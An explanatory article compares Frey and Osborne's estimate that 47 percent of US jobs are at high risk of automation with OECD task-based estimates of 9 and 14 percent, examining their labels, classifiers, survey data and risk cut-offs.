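# Frey and Osborne's 47 percent estimate and the task-based estimates that challenged it

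## How did Frey and Osborne arrive at 47 percent, and what does the number claim?

The claim that 47 percent of American employment is at high risk of automation comes from *The Future of Employment*, a 2013 University of Oxford working paper by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, published in a journal in 2017. They gave each of 702 US occupations a probability of "computerisation", meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment, including robots, and then counted the workers in the occupations that scored highest. Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, report in their critique *Behind the headline number* (2019) that the study had more than 4,100 citations by August 2019 and that other researchers had applied its scores to countries from Japan to South Africa. Two working papers for the OECD, an organisation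 of mostly rich countries, reworked the scores using survey answers from individual workers and produced much lower estimates, 9 percent in 2016 and 14 percent in 2018.

Much of the disagreement is about what exactly is at risk. An occupation is a category in an official classification, such as "retail salespersons", and covers many workers. A job is one worker's position. A task is a single activity within a job, such as checking an invoice or calming a customer. Frey and Osborne scored whole occupations for automatability, meaning whether machines could technically do the work, regardless of cost, the law or the employer's wishes.

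### From routine tasks to three bottlenecks

Economists already had a theory of which work computers take over. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane classified tasks as manual or cognitive, and as routine or non-routine. A routine task follows explicit rules that a programmer can write down. On their view, computers replace people in routine tasks, whether in assembly or bookkeeping, and make people who do non-routine cognitive work more productive. Osborne and Frey (2018) point out in *Automation and the future of work* that jobs heavy in routine tasks had been disappearing since 1980, which fits the theory.

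By 2013 the boundary between routine and non-routine tasks had moved. Autor, Levy and Murnane had named driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque as examples of non-routine work. In 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves, and software could read much handwriting. With machine learning, programmers no longer had to spell out every rule, but they needed many examples and a measurable standard of success. United Nations documents, which human experts translate into six languages, provided both for Google Translate. Frey and Osborne concluded that, with enough data, machines could already do almost any task outside three "engineering bottlenecks".

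The perception and manipulation bottleneck is the difficulty of finding and handling irregular objects in cluttered places. A robot can cross a warehouse built for wheeled machines but not most homes, and it has trouble noticing and recovering when it drops something. Creative intelligence is the ability to come up with ideas or objects that are both new and valuable. Frey and Osborne argued that computers can easily produce novelty, but that human values are hard to state clearly enough to program. Social intelligence covers negotiation, persuasion and care. Machines struggled to recognise emotion in real time and lacked the common sense that people bring to a conversation, and chat programs kept failing to pass as human in the annual Loebner Prize contest. Frey and Osborne thought occupations that rely heavily on any of these abilities were unlikely to be automated over the next decade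 or two.

Frey and Osborne acknowledged that employers can redesign work to remove the part that is hard to automate. The robot maker Kiva Systems, for example, solved warehouse navigation by sticking bar codes on the floor.

The paper also expresses the argument as an equation for output, Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) × L_NS^β. Here L_S is labour in tasks open to computers, C is computer capital, L_NS is labour in bottleneck tasks, and β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the bottleneck tasks in production. Because the equation adds L_S and C, a unit of one can replace a unit of the other, and cheaper computers push workers out of the tasks open to computers and into the bottleneck tasks. The 47 percent came from a separate statistical exercise that did not use this equation.

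### Seventy labels and nine variables

Frey and Osborne had no historical data on which occupations the new technology had taken over, because the technology was too young, so they began with judgement. They used O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of the tasks, skills and abilities that each occupation involves. Drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they and a group of machine learning researchers read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and answered one question about each: "Can the tasks of this job be sufficiently specified ..."

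The group labelled only the occupations it felt surest about. An occupation got a 1 if the group thought machines could do all of its tasks, after any simplification it could foresee, and a 0 otherwise. Thirty-seven occupations got a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, paralegals, dishwashers and accountants. Another 33 got a 0, including surgeons, clergy, plumbers and waiters.

To extend these judgments to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne needed measurements that O*NET reports in the same form for every occupation. They chose nine to represent the bottlenecks.

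| Bottleneck | O*NET variables |
| --- | --- |
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; working in cramped spaces and awkward positions |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

For eight of the nine variables, O*NET records the level of ability the work demands. Screwing in a light bulb, for example, takes a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges quickly takes a medium level, and performing open-heart surgery takes a high level. The ninth variable records how often the work is done in a cramped space. Coelli and Borland count 246 characteristics in O*NET and find no detailed reason for choosing these nine over plausible alternatives such as complex problem-solving or writing.

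### The classifier and its test

The next step was to find a rule linking the nine numbers to the labels. Frey and Osborne supposed that each occupation has a hidden automatability score f, which can be any number, and turned it into a probability with the logistic formula:

P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The probability stays between 0 and 1 however large f becomes.

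The next step is to work out f from the nine variables. The simplest method, a linear one, multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so an extra point of originality always counts the same. Frey and Osborne preferred a Gaussian process classifier, which does not assume fixed weights. It treats f as an unknown smooth function of the nine variables and assumes that occupations with similar profiles have similar values of f. Each label of 1 raises the estimate of f for similar occupations, and each 0 lowers it. An unlabelled occupation's score depends mainly on the labelled occupations it resembles, and if it resembles none of them, its score moves towards 0.5. A variable can therefore matter a great deal for some kinds of occupation and hardly at all for others.

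Frey and Osborne tested each method by training it on a random half of the 70 labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. They repeated this a hundred times with different halves and measured performance by the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 (automatable) higher than a randomly chosen one labelled 0. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1. The Gaussian process they chose averaged 0.894, a close variant 0.893 and the linear model 0.827.

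That is a good result for so little data, and it supports the choice of a non-linear model. Lippolis (2019), in *Making Sense of Predictions About New Technologies and Jobs in Developing Countries*, objects that Frey and Osborne report only the average and not how much the result varied between splits, which matters because each training set has only 35 occupations. He also objects to labelling only the clear cases. If the relationship between bottlenecks and automatability changes in the middle of the range, examples from the two ends are a poor guide to it, and many of the 632 unlabelled occupations are probably in the middle.

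### From 702 scores to 47 percent

Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on all 70 labels and used it to produce a probability for each of the 702 occupations. They classed occupations below 0.3 as low risk, those from 0.3 to 0.7 as medium risk, and those above 0.7 as high risk.

| Occupation | Hand label | Probability | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians and surgeons | 0 | 0.0042 | Low |
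| Computer and information research scientists | none | 0.015 | Low |
| Light truck or delivery services drivers | 1 | 0.69 | Medium |
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | none | 0.79 | High |
| Retail salespersons | none | 0.92 | High |
| Accountants and auditors | 1 | 0.94 | High |
| Waiters and waitresses | 0 | 0.94 | High |

The 0.79 for heavy truck drivers is the model's estimated probability that truck driving belongs with the fully automatable occupations, not the share of their tasks that machines could do or the share of drivers they could replace.

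Finally, Frey and Osborne added up 2010 employment in each risk category. High-risk occupations held 47 percent of employment, medium-risk ones 19 percent and low-risk ones 33 percent (the figures don't sum to 100 because of rounding). The 702 occupations employed 138 million people, so 47 percent is about 65 million. Frey and Osborne counted every worker in an occupation the same way, so the high-risk total includes all heavy truck drivers but no delivery drivers, whose occupation scored 0.69. This suggests how much the total depends on the 0.7 cutoff. Most office support, transport and factory work was high-risk, as was much sales and service work. Management, teaching, health care, science and the arts were mostly low-risk. Pay and education fell as the probability rose.

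### The waiters and Eatsa

The model could depart from the experts' labels. The experts labelled waiters 0, for not automatable, but the model gave them a 0.94 probability of automation. Frey and Osborne intended this, because they treated the labels as noisy measurements and wanted the classifier to correct stray errors. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that the model finally agreed with the experts on 81 percent of the occupations labelled automatable and 94 percent of the rest. Those percentages match the published ranking if occupations above 0.7 are counted as automatable. Seven occupations labelled 1 fall below that threshold, including surveyors, bus drivers and delivery drivers, and two labelled 0 are above it: waiters, and hunters and trappers.

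In their 2018 article, Osborne and Frey present waiters as a success for the algorithm. It had identified similarities between waiters' work and that of automatable occupations, and they say it was "proven right" when Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, opened in 2016.

Eatsa did exist, but it is weak evidence. Its first branch opened in San Francisco in 2015, according to SFist (2019), a local news site. Customers ordered on a phone or tablet and collected a quinoa bowl from a cubbyhole, while five or six cooks worked out of sight, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Automated, but Not Antisocial* (2015). The company shut most of its branches in October 2017, six months before Osborne and Frey cited it, and closed the last one in February 2019. In July 2019, Axios' *Eatsa partners with Starbucks, rebrands as Brightloom* reported that the firm had changed its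 name and now sold ordering technology to other restaurants.

Eatsa's commercial failure doesn't refute a score that was only about technical possibility, and the labelling question allowed simplifications such as leaving out table service. But Eatsa did without waiters by selling a different kind of lunch, so it offers little evidence about whether machines can do what waiters do in the restaurants that employ them.

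### The case against the labels

The classifier learns only from the labels, so a mistake repeated across many of them will distort its estimates, although a single wrong label may have little effect. Coelli and Borland direct most of their criticism at the labels.

Coelli and Borland start with accountants and auditors, whom the experts labelled 1, meaning that every task in the occupation could be automated. O*NET lists 17 tasks for the occupation. Some are clerical, such as checking inventory against the ledger. Others include interviewing workers, conferring with company officials, supervising audits and advising on the systems that automate bookkeeping. Coelli and Borland find it hard to see how the group agreed on a 1. Part of their case relies on the view, common in 2019, that AI can't interpret information, and language models have since weakened that view. But the objection still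 holds, because the experts were supposed to be judging the equipment of 2013.

The wording of the question is also a problem, because experts who assume that big data is available ignore the work of gathering it, which is a large part of many skilled occupations. Coelli and Borland looked at the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations that got a 1, among them loan officers, cost estimators and market research analysts. In 12 of them, "getting information" is at least as important as in the average occupation. If software replaces these workers, someone or something still has to collect its data.

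Their most technical objection concerns dexterity. If perception and manipulation are a bottleneck to automation, occupations that demand nimble hands should have a lower predicted risk, but in the results they have a higher one. Frey and Osborne's table gives an average manual dexterity of 22 for low-risk occupations and 36 for high-risk ones, and Coelli and Borland find that all three perception and manipulation variables rise with the predicted probability of automation across the full ranking. Among the 70 hand-labelled occupations, the three variables show no clear relation to automatability. The experts had given a label of 1, meaning automatable, to sewing machine operators, sheet metal workers and electronic equipment assemblers, all of whom work with their hands.

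This is less damning than it sounds, because managers and teachers need little dexterity and a lot of social skill, so dexterity can rise with risk merely because social skill falls. When Coelli and Borland fit a simple logistic model to the 70 labels with all nine variables at once, manual dexterity and cramped work lower the odds of a 1, as the theory requires, but finger dexterity and negotiation raise them, contrary to the theory. With 70 data points and nine overlapping variables, none of these estimates is firm. The exercise does establish that the ranking hardly reflects one of the three bottlenecks on which the paper's argument depends.

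Some individual scores are also odd. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) singles out compensation and benefits managers, who score 96 percent. Human resources managers, whose work is surely similar, score 0.55 percent.

In the 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne concede that subjective judgements are hard to replicate and can be biased towards what the researcher already believes. They defend their labels by arguing that they labelled only the occupations they were most confident about, that the O*NET variables correct errors, and that the hidden-label test found their judgements "systematically and consistently related" to those variables. They add that small changes to the set of 70 labelled occupations would be unlikely to alter the results much, because the test worked across a hundred different splits.

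The test rules out careless or random labelling. It cannot reveal a shared bias, because the hidden labels used to check the classifier came from the same people. If the whole group had overrated what machines could do with physical work, for example, the classifier would have learned the error, reproduced it on the hidden half and still achieved a high AUC. The group's confidence in its labels doesn't rule out bias either, since, as Lippolis observes, people can be both confident and biased. He contrasts the exercise with the economist Alan Blinder's 2009 ranking of how easily US occupations could move offshore, which also relied on judgement. Blinder set out his ground rules and compared his ranking with those of other raters. The rank correlation was 0.6 with a team at Harvard Business School and only 0.38 with an experienced human resources professional. Frey and Osborne report no second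 set of raters and don't say how the group settled disagreements, so nobody knows how much another panel's labels would have differed.

### Was it a prediction?

Headlines presented the 47 percent as a forecast of mass unemployment. Osborne and Frey replied in 2018 that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and "said nothing about the pace" of automation. The study measured how much existing work was exposed to new technology. They suggested that an observer in 1900 would have reached a similar figure. Over 40 percent of the workforce was in farming then, compared with less than 2 percent now.

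The 2013 text supports what Frey and Osborne have said about job losses. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they listed wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance among the factors they left out. They also did not count any new jobs that the technology might create.

Frey and Osborne wrote that high-risk occupations are potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or ...". The next sentence calls the probability axis "a rough timeline" on which high-scoring occupations are likely to give way to computers "relatively soon". The paper then describes two waves of automation, the first starting soon and the second coming after a plateau, once machines master creative and social work. Comparing the estimate with the OECD's, Frey told the New Statesman that it was the "most methodologically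 solid prediction out there". *Robot-proof* (2019), published by the Oxford Martin School, where both men worked, calls it "a startling prediction".

The timeline has no basis in the method, because no date enters the calculation. The experts judged whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the work, and the classifier measured how closely other occupations resembled the ones they had judged automatable. A score of 0.94 rather than 0.75 means a more certain classification, and reading it as an earlier date requires an extra assumption. The two waves have no firmer basis. Coelli and Borland think the scores bunch near 0 and 1 mainly because a logistic model fitted to an almost even split of ones and zeros tends to produce that shape. Lippolis adds that the paper is never quite clear about whether it describes what machines could do at the time or forecasts what they would be able to do later.

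Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American workers in 2010 were in occupations that machines would probably be technically able to take over completely by some point between roughly 2023 and 2033. They were predicting what technology could do and did not forecast employment. Their claim is narrower than the headlines suggested, but bolder than the 2018 denial implies.

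## How did the two OECD working papers arrive at 9 and 14 percent?

Both OECD papers begin with the objection that Frey and Osborne gave every worker in an occupation the same probability of automation. People who share an occupational title often do different tasks, and even a high-risk occupation usually includes some tasks that are hard to automate. In support, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, cite Autor and Handel (2013), who showed that tasks vary widely within US occupations. They also cite Spitz-Oener (2006), who found that most of the adjustment to earlier computers happened inside occupations, as workers changed what they did, and much less through some occupations growing and others shrinking.

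The objection matters even more outside the United States. By 2016 several researchers had applied Frey and Osborne's scores to other countries' employment figures and reported 35 percent of jobs at risk in Finland, 59 percent in Germany and between 45 and more than 60 percent across Europe. This occupation-based approach assumes that a German bookkeeper does the same work as an American one. The two OECD papers use a task-based approach, which estimates the probability of automation for each worker's job from the tasks the worker reports.

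Both papers use data from PIAAC, the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests people's literacy and numeracy and asks how often they do particular tasks at work, such as selling, advising or using their hands. Arntz and colleagues reused Frey and Osborne's finished scores, and the 2018 paper reused the hand labels behind those scores, so neither team asked experts for new judgements about machines.

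### Which score belongs to which worker?

Arntz and colleagues wanted to learn from American workers how tasks relate to Frey and Osborne's scores, so they had to give each American in PIAAC a score. This was difficult because Frey and Osborne had scored 702 occupations, while the survey data record only the two-digit codes of ISCO, the international classification of occupations, which sort all work into 43 groups. Human resources managers (0.0055) and compensation and benefits managers (0.96), for example, both fall into the group of administrative and commercial managers, so a respondent from that group could have either score, or one of several others.

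Arntz and colleagues therefore made a copy of each respondent for every score that he or she might have. They then alternated between two steps, a procedure that statisticians call an expectation-maximisation algorithm. The first step is a regression:

y_ij = Σ β_n x_in + ε_ij

Here y_ij is the score for copy j of worker i, x_in is the worker's n-th characteristic, β_n is the weight of that characteristic and ε_ij is the error. A transformation keeps the predictions between 0 and 1. In the first round all copies of a worker count equally.

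The regression yields one prediction per worker, ŷ_i, because all copies of a worker share the same characteristics. In the second step, the copies whose scores lie close to that prediction gain weight and the others lose it:

w_ij = f(ŷ_i − y_ij) / Σ_k f(ŷ_i − y_ik)

The function f is the standard bell curve, which is highest where the prediction equals the score. The regression then runs again with the new weights, and the two steps repeat until the weights converge.

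The reweighting seems to change the weights less than one might expect. Suppose a manager has only the two candidate scores above, 0.0055 and 0.96, and the regression predicts 0.20. If the scores enter the formula on a scale from 0 to 1, the weights move from 50–50 to about 57–43. Both scores still carry substantial weight, so the procedure doesn't really assign the manager to one occupation.

### What goes into the prediction

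The regression uses about forty characteristics. Twenty-five describe tasks, and the rest include sex, age, education, test scores, income, firm size and whether the worker supervises anyone. PIAAC records how often people do a task but not how long they spend on it, so Arntz and colleagues converted the answers into rough shares of working time. They coded "less than once a week" as 1/7, for instance, and divided each number by the worker's total. On this measure, a daily five-minute phone call counts as much as a daily task that takes all morning.

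The published coefficients are hard to compare directly, because a task share might vary by a few hundredths while a worker either has a degree or doesn't. The table below multiplies each coefficient by a typical difference between workers. The last column shows the resulting change in the hidden score f from Frey and Osborne's logistic formula.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | Difference between two workers | Change in f |
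| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker's education | −0.497 | highest level instead of lowest | −0.50 |
| Education the job requires | −0.479 | tertiary instead of less | −0.48 |
| Influencing people | −4.522 | one standard deviation more | −0.14 |
| Presenting | −4.884 | one standard deviation more | −0.08 |
| Cooperating with others | −0.008 | one standard deviation more | −0.01 |
| Using fingers or hands | +1.085 | one standard deviation more | +0.07 |
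| Selling | +2.782 | one standard deviation more | +0.09 |

Although the estimate is known as task-based, it depends a good deal on the worker's schooling. The two education variables together can lower a probability of 0.5 to 0.27, while a one-standard-deviation increase in influencing lowers it only to about 0.47. However, differences in many tasks can add up, and education may stand in for skilled tasks that the survey misses.

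### Nine percent

Arntz and colleagues used the fitted model to predict a probability of automation for every American worker in the sample, and 9 percent had a probability of 0.7 or above. When they assigned Frey and Osborne's scores directly to the same workers, most jobs scored near 0 or 1, as in the 2013 study. The model's predictions were much closer to the middle, with a US average of 38 percent and a median of 35 percent.

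They then applied the American coefficients to workers in the other countries, 21 in all, assuming that a given mix of tasks is equally automatable everywhere. The average was again 9 percent. Korea and Estonia had the lowest share of high-risk jobs, at 6 percent, and Austria, Germany and Spain had the highest, at 12 percent.

Differences in industries and occupations explained little of the gap between countries, but education often explained much of it. Austria's share is 3.2 percentage points above the American one. Austrians do less automatable work than Americans with the same schooling, which by itself would put Austria 2.2 points lower. But fewer Austrians have a higher education, and that adds 5.5 points.

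Within countries, risk is much lower for more educated workers. In the United States, 44 percent of workers who left school after the lower secondary level are in high-risk jobs, compared with 1 percent or fewer of those with a university degree. Part of this gap arises because education is one of the variables used to predict risk. Income is also a predictor, so part of the gap between income groups arises the same way.

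For Germany, Arntz and colleagues could compare their 12 percent with other work. Dengler and Matthes had used a different method in 2015 and put 15 percent of German jobs at risk. In a survey of German employees, 13 percent thought it likely that a machine would replace them, though this reflects employees' expectations more than what machines can do. Arntz and colleagues warn that their own figure may be too high because it still depends on experts, who they think tend to overrate new technology.

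### The bookkeepers and the salespeople

Arntz and colleagues argue that the estimate drops so far because people in supposedly high-risk occupations often do tasks that are hard to automate, especially ones that involve other people.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's score | Workers with neither group work nor face-to-face contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 98% | 24% |
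| Retail salespersons | 92% | 4% |

These percentages come from a different survey, the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative, which records occupations in enough detail to identify bookkeeping clerks. They illustrate the argument but were not used to calculate the 9 percent.

The examples count somewhat against Frey and Osborne, because a label of 1 was supposed to mean that machines could do *all* the tasks in an occupation. If machines can't deal with customers, then 96 percent of retail salespersons have at least one task that rules out full automation.

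But contact with people is a poor sign that a task is hard to automate. Frey and Osborne had already remarked that cashiers deal with customers all day without needing much social intelligence. Cashiers seldom have to negotiate with anyone or persuade them. Sometimes the contact exists only because a person does the job, and a self-service till can replace the cashier without being able to hold a conversation. Contact is a slightly better sign for bookkeepers, who may meet a client to settle a dispute or work out what a missing receipt was for, but the survey figures don't separate those meetings from ones where the bookkeeper just hands over a folder.

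Arntz and colleagues' regression gives the examples little support either. Selling, which is what retail salespersons do, raises the predicted probability of automation, and so does exchanging information. The text lists cooperation with colleagues among the things that lower it, but the coefficient is close to zero. Negotiating has no clear effect. The social tasks that lower the probability substantially are influencing people, training them, giving presentations and planning their work, which are more typical of managers and teachers than of shop staff. The regression therefore picks up something like Frey and Osborne's social intelligence bottleneck, but it doesn't show that meeting customers protects a job.

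### Back to the seventy labels

Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, also used PIAAC to score individual jobs. Arntz and colleagues had fitted their model to the output of Frey and Osborne's classifier, including its odd scores. Nedelkoska and Quintini instead used the 70 hand-labelled occupations because they wanted to stay closer to the experts' original assessment.

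To do this, they needed to find those occupations in the survey, which two-digit codes don't allow. The Canadian data have four-digit codes, which divide work into more than 400 groups, according to Quintini's (2019) conference slides, *Automation, Skills Use and Training*. Canada also had the largest sample. They gave each Canadian worker in a hand-labelled occupation that occupation's label, so a cashier counted as a 1 and a surgeon as a 0, whatever tasks they reported.

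Nedelkoska and Quintini then chose their predictors. They left out age, sex and other personal characteristics and looked for PIAAC questions that resembled Frey and Osborne's nine O*NET variables. The use of hands and fingers could represent perception and manipulation, and problem-solving could represent creative intelligence. Questions about teaching, advising, influencing and planning for others could represent social intelligence. The match is imperfect, and PIAAC has no close equivalent of "assisting and caring for others". That gap may explain Quintini's warning of a "potential over-estimate at low end", since the job of a care assistant who seldom gives advice or plans anyone's work would look more automatable than it is.

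Nedelkoska and Quintini then fitted a logistic regression to the Canadian data and applied its weights to workers in all 32 countries. Logistic regression is easier to follow than a Gaussian process, but this kind of linear model had done worse in Frey and Osborne's test. In *Who is at risk of automation?* (2020), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Temizel points out that Nedelkoska and Quintini don't report how well their model performs or whether another country's data would have suited it better.

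Nedelkoska and Quintini find that risk falls steadily as education and wages rise. Because they left personal characteristics out of their predictors, they did not build this pattern into their estimates. Risk also peaks among teenagers, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018), because young people and adults with the same job title seem to do different things at work. An occupation-based estimate could not have found this, since it gives a sixteen-year-old shop assistant and her forty-year-old colleague the same score.

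### Fourteen percent, and the 32 percent below it

Across the 32 countries, 14 percent of jobs had a probability of automation above 0.7, or more than 66 million workers according to IZA World of Labor. Another 32 percent were between 0.5 and 0.7. MIT's *OECD estimates 14% of jobs at high risk of automation* puts 26 percent below 0.3, which leaves 28 percent between 0.3 and 0.5. The median job had a probability of 0.48, according to ANSA's *Labour* (2018).

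Because so many jobs are near the middle, the headline figure depends heavily on the cutoff. Counting every job above 0.5 would raise it from 14 percent to 46 percent. That is almost the same as Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, but their estimate uses a stricter cutoff and covers only the United States.

Nedelkoska and Quintini treat the 32 percent as jobs that will probably survive but change considerably, because machines could take over a significant share of their tasks. That may well happen, but it doesn't follow from the calculation. As with Frey and Osborne's scores, a probability of 0.6 doesn't mean that machines could do 60 percent of a job's tasks. Lippolis notes that the labels don't distinguish between degrees of partial automatability. An occupation that was almost fully automatable got the same 0 as one that was barely automatable, so the output of a model trained on those labels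 contains no information about partial automation.

The countries differ far more than in the 2016 paper. ANSA reports that 6 percent of jobs are at high risk in Norway and 33 percent in Slovakia. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* (2021) gives the same estimates as 6.5 and 34.6 percent. Quintini attributes about 70 percent of the differences between countries to what workers do within the same industry and 30 percent to the mix of industries. She uses Norway and Slovakia to show how much the tasks in a given job can vary.

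Arntz and colleagues, however, had found almost no gap between those two countries, with 10 percent in Norway and 11 in Slovakia. Both papers used PIAAC, and their estimates derive from the same 70 labels. Their averages of 9 and 14 percent are roughly similar, but Slovakia is close to the average in the first paper and an outlier in the second. The choice of predictors and training data evidently matters a great deal.

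Nedelkoska and Quintini also applied their method to national surveys from Germany and the United Kingdom, to test whether it was robust to different data. Temizel later re-estimated the model. She compared training data from different countries, chose the best fit and applied the result to 33 countries, three of them outside the OECD. She again got about 14 percent overall, and 10 percent for the United States, very close to Arntz and colleagues' 9. Her estimates suggest that the 14 percent doesn't depend on the choice of Canada. She used the same labels, however, so her estimates don't test whether those were right.

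| | Frey and Osborne | Arntz and colleagues | Nedelkoska and Quintini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit scored | Occupation | Individual worker's job | Individual worker's job |
| Source of labels | Experts' labels for 70 occupations | Frey and Osborne's finished scores | The same 70 expert labels |
| Predictors | Nine O*NET variables for the bottlenecks | Some forty PIAAC variables, including tasks, education, sex, income and firm size | PIAAC questions chosen to match the bottlenecks |
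| Model | Gaussian process classifier | Regression alternating with reweighting of candidate scores | Logistic regression |
| Countries | United States | 21, using a model fitted to US workers | 32, using a model fitted to Canadian workers |
| Share at high risk | 47% | 9%, both in the US and on average | 14% across the 32 countries |

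## Why do the occupation and task approaches give such different answers?

Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk, while Arntz and colleagues estimated 9 percent. Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimate of 14 percent covers 32 countries, but *Digitalization and the Future of Work* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2019) reports that their figure for the United States alone is 10 percent. Researchers have offered three explanations for the gap: workers who share an occupation may do very different jobs, the survey data may be too coarse to tell occupations apart, or the 0.7 cut-off for high risk may exaggerate a smaller disagreement.

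### What the 38 percent measures

In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (2017), the same three economists, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, tried to isolate the effect of differences between workers. They report that the automation risk of US jobs falls from 38 to 9 percent, other things equal, when they account for the range of tasks within occupations.

The 38 percent comes from Arntz and colleagues' own model and is unrelated to the average probability of 38 percent in their 2016 paper. They gave the model the median answers for each worker's occupation instead of the worker's own answers, so everyone in an occupation had the same task profile, and 38 percent of workers came out at high risk. With each worker's own answers to the same survey, the same model puts 9 percent at high risk. In the 2019 chapter, they therefore attribute the step from 47 to 38 percent to data and method,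 and the much larger step from 38 to 9 percent to variation between workers. They think people in seemingly automatable occupations specialise in different tasks that are hard to automate, which a typical profile of the occupation misses.

The median can misrepresent an occupation, though. If one of three clerks only trains new staff, another only gives presentations and the third only persuades clients, the median for each task is zero because two of the three never do it. The median clerk therefore does none of these tasks, which lower the predicted risk, although every real clerk does one. If Arntz and colleagues took the median separately for each task, part of the fall from 38 to 9 percent comes from replacing an artificial worker with real ones. Frey and Osborne's O*NET ratings are averages, which don't have this problem, so the 38 percent figure doesn't closely represent their approach.

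Variation between jobs in the same occupation can explain at most part of the gap. Retail salespersons score 0.92. Suppose this is the correct average for individual salespersons' jobs. Every job below 0.7 falls short of 1 by more than 0.3, but the average shortfall is only 0.08, so at most 0.08/0.3, or 27 percent, of the jobs can be below 0.7. Frey and Osborne's high-risk occupations have an average score of about 0.9, so by the same reasoning no more than about a third of their jobs can be below 0.7. For the estimate to fall from 47 percent to 9, the scores themselves would have to be too high.

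Arntz and colleagues argue that Frey and Osborne's automation scores are too high, because descriptions of occupations may miss newer tasks that are harder to automate. But they fitted their model to those scores and had no independent information to correct them with.

### Thirty-nine groups

Coelli and Borland doubt that differences between workers in the same occupation explain the fall. In a footnote, they attribute it mainly to the PIAAC data, which have only 39 occupation groups and cover a fixed list of tasks. They refer readers to their unpublished manuscript, *Estimating the automation risk of Australian jobs* (2019), for the full argument. They had already applied the method to Australia themselves, with Zierahn's help, in *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs?*

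An invented example illustrates how broad groups can lower the estimate. Suppose a group contains two occupations of equal size, one with a score of 0.95 and the other with 0.10. On Frey and Osborne's method, half the workers are at high risk. Now suppose the survey records only the group, and the workers' answers give no clue to which of the two occupations they belong to. The best prediction for everyone is then the average:

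(0.95 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.525

No worker now has an automation probability above 0.7, so the high-risk share has fallen from 50 percent to zero, even though everyone within each occupation may do identical work.

The real case is less extreme, because people's answers about their tasks reveal something about their occupation. But Arntz and colleagues' reweighting, which they used to sort workers into the right occupations, seems to change the weights only a little, so a lot of averaging probably remains.

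Broad groups also weaken the comparison between 38 and 9 percent. Arntz and colleagues had no finer codes in 2017 either, so each "occupation" they compared is a broad group. Waiters and hairdressers share a group, for example, so the variation within it includes the difference between their jobs, which Frey and Osborne's 702 occupations had already captured.

Averaging explains only part of the difference, because it narrows the spread of scores without changing their mean. Coelli and Borland's figures imply that Frey and Osborne's scores average more than 0.5 across American workers, while the scores from the 2016 paper's model average 0.38. One possible reason is that Arntz and colleagues initially gave all the candidate scores in a group equal weight, so a small occupation counted as much as a large one.

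Two studies with finer occupation codes also produced low estimates. Nedelkoska and Quintini's data distinguished 440 occupations, and they trained their model on the hand labels, so they had no candidate scores to average. Pouliakas (2018), in *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market*, used the same 70 labels with a different survey, which covered about 49,000 EU employees, about 14,000 of whom had given a job title or described their work in detail. He estimated that about 14 percent of workers were at very high risk. Arntz and colleagues conclude in their 2019 chapter that data and method don't explain the gap.

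The two studies show that a low figure doesn't require broad occupation codes. But a survey's questions can also be coarse. Pouliakas had to represent dexterity with answers about "technical skills", which include knowledge of particular products, and he concedes that the link is poor or absent for work posture and caring for others. If the questions can't separate an automatable occupation from one that isn't, the model will give both a score near the middle, however precise the codes are. In their footnote, Coelli and Borland object to the limited list of tasks as well as to the 39 groups.

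None of these studies observed whether a particular worker's job could be automated. They all depend on the same 70 labels, each of which covers a whole occupation. For example, two cashiers both count as a 1 in Nedelkoska and Quintini's training data, even if one of them often advises customers. Suppose the fitted model gives her 0.55 and her colleague 0.85. Her job may be harder to automate, or the model may have misclassified her. Finding out which would require a separate judgement of her job, and neither OECD paper has one.

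### Moving the cut-off

The 0.7 cut-off affects the studies differently because their scores are distributed differently. Frey and Osborne's scores cluster near 0 and 1, while those in the two OECD papers are mostly nearer the middle. Coelli and Borland recalculated the high-risk share at several cut-offs, using Frey and Osborne's scores and scores from two logistic models of their own, fitted to the same labels and O*NET variables. They counted only employees, which may be why they get 48 percent instead of 47 at the 0.7 cut-off.

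| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's scores | Simple logistic model | Extended logistic model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

Nedelkoska and Quintini's estimate is even more sensitive to the cut-off, because their median job has a 0.48 probability of automation. At a cut-off of 0.5, the share of jobs at risk is 46 percent in their estimate and 64 percent in Frey and Osborne's. The two estimates cover different countries, but this gap is much smaller than the one between 14 and 47 percent.

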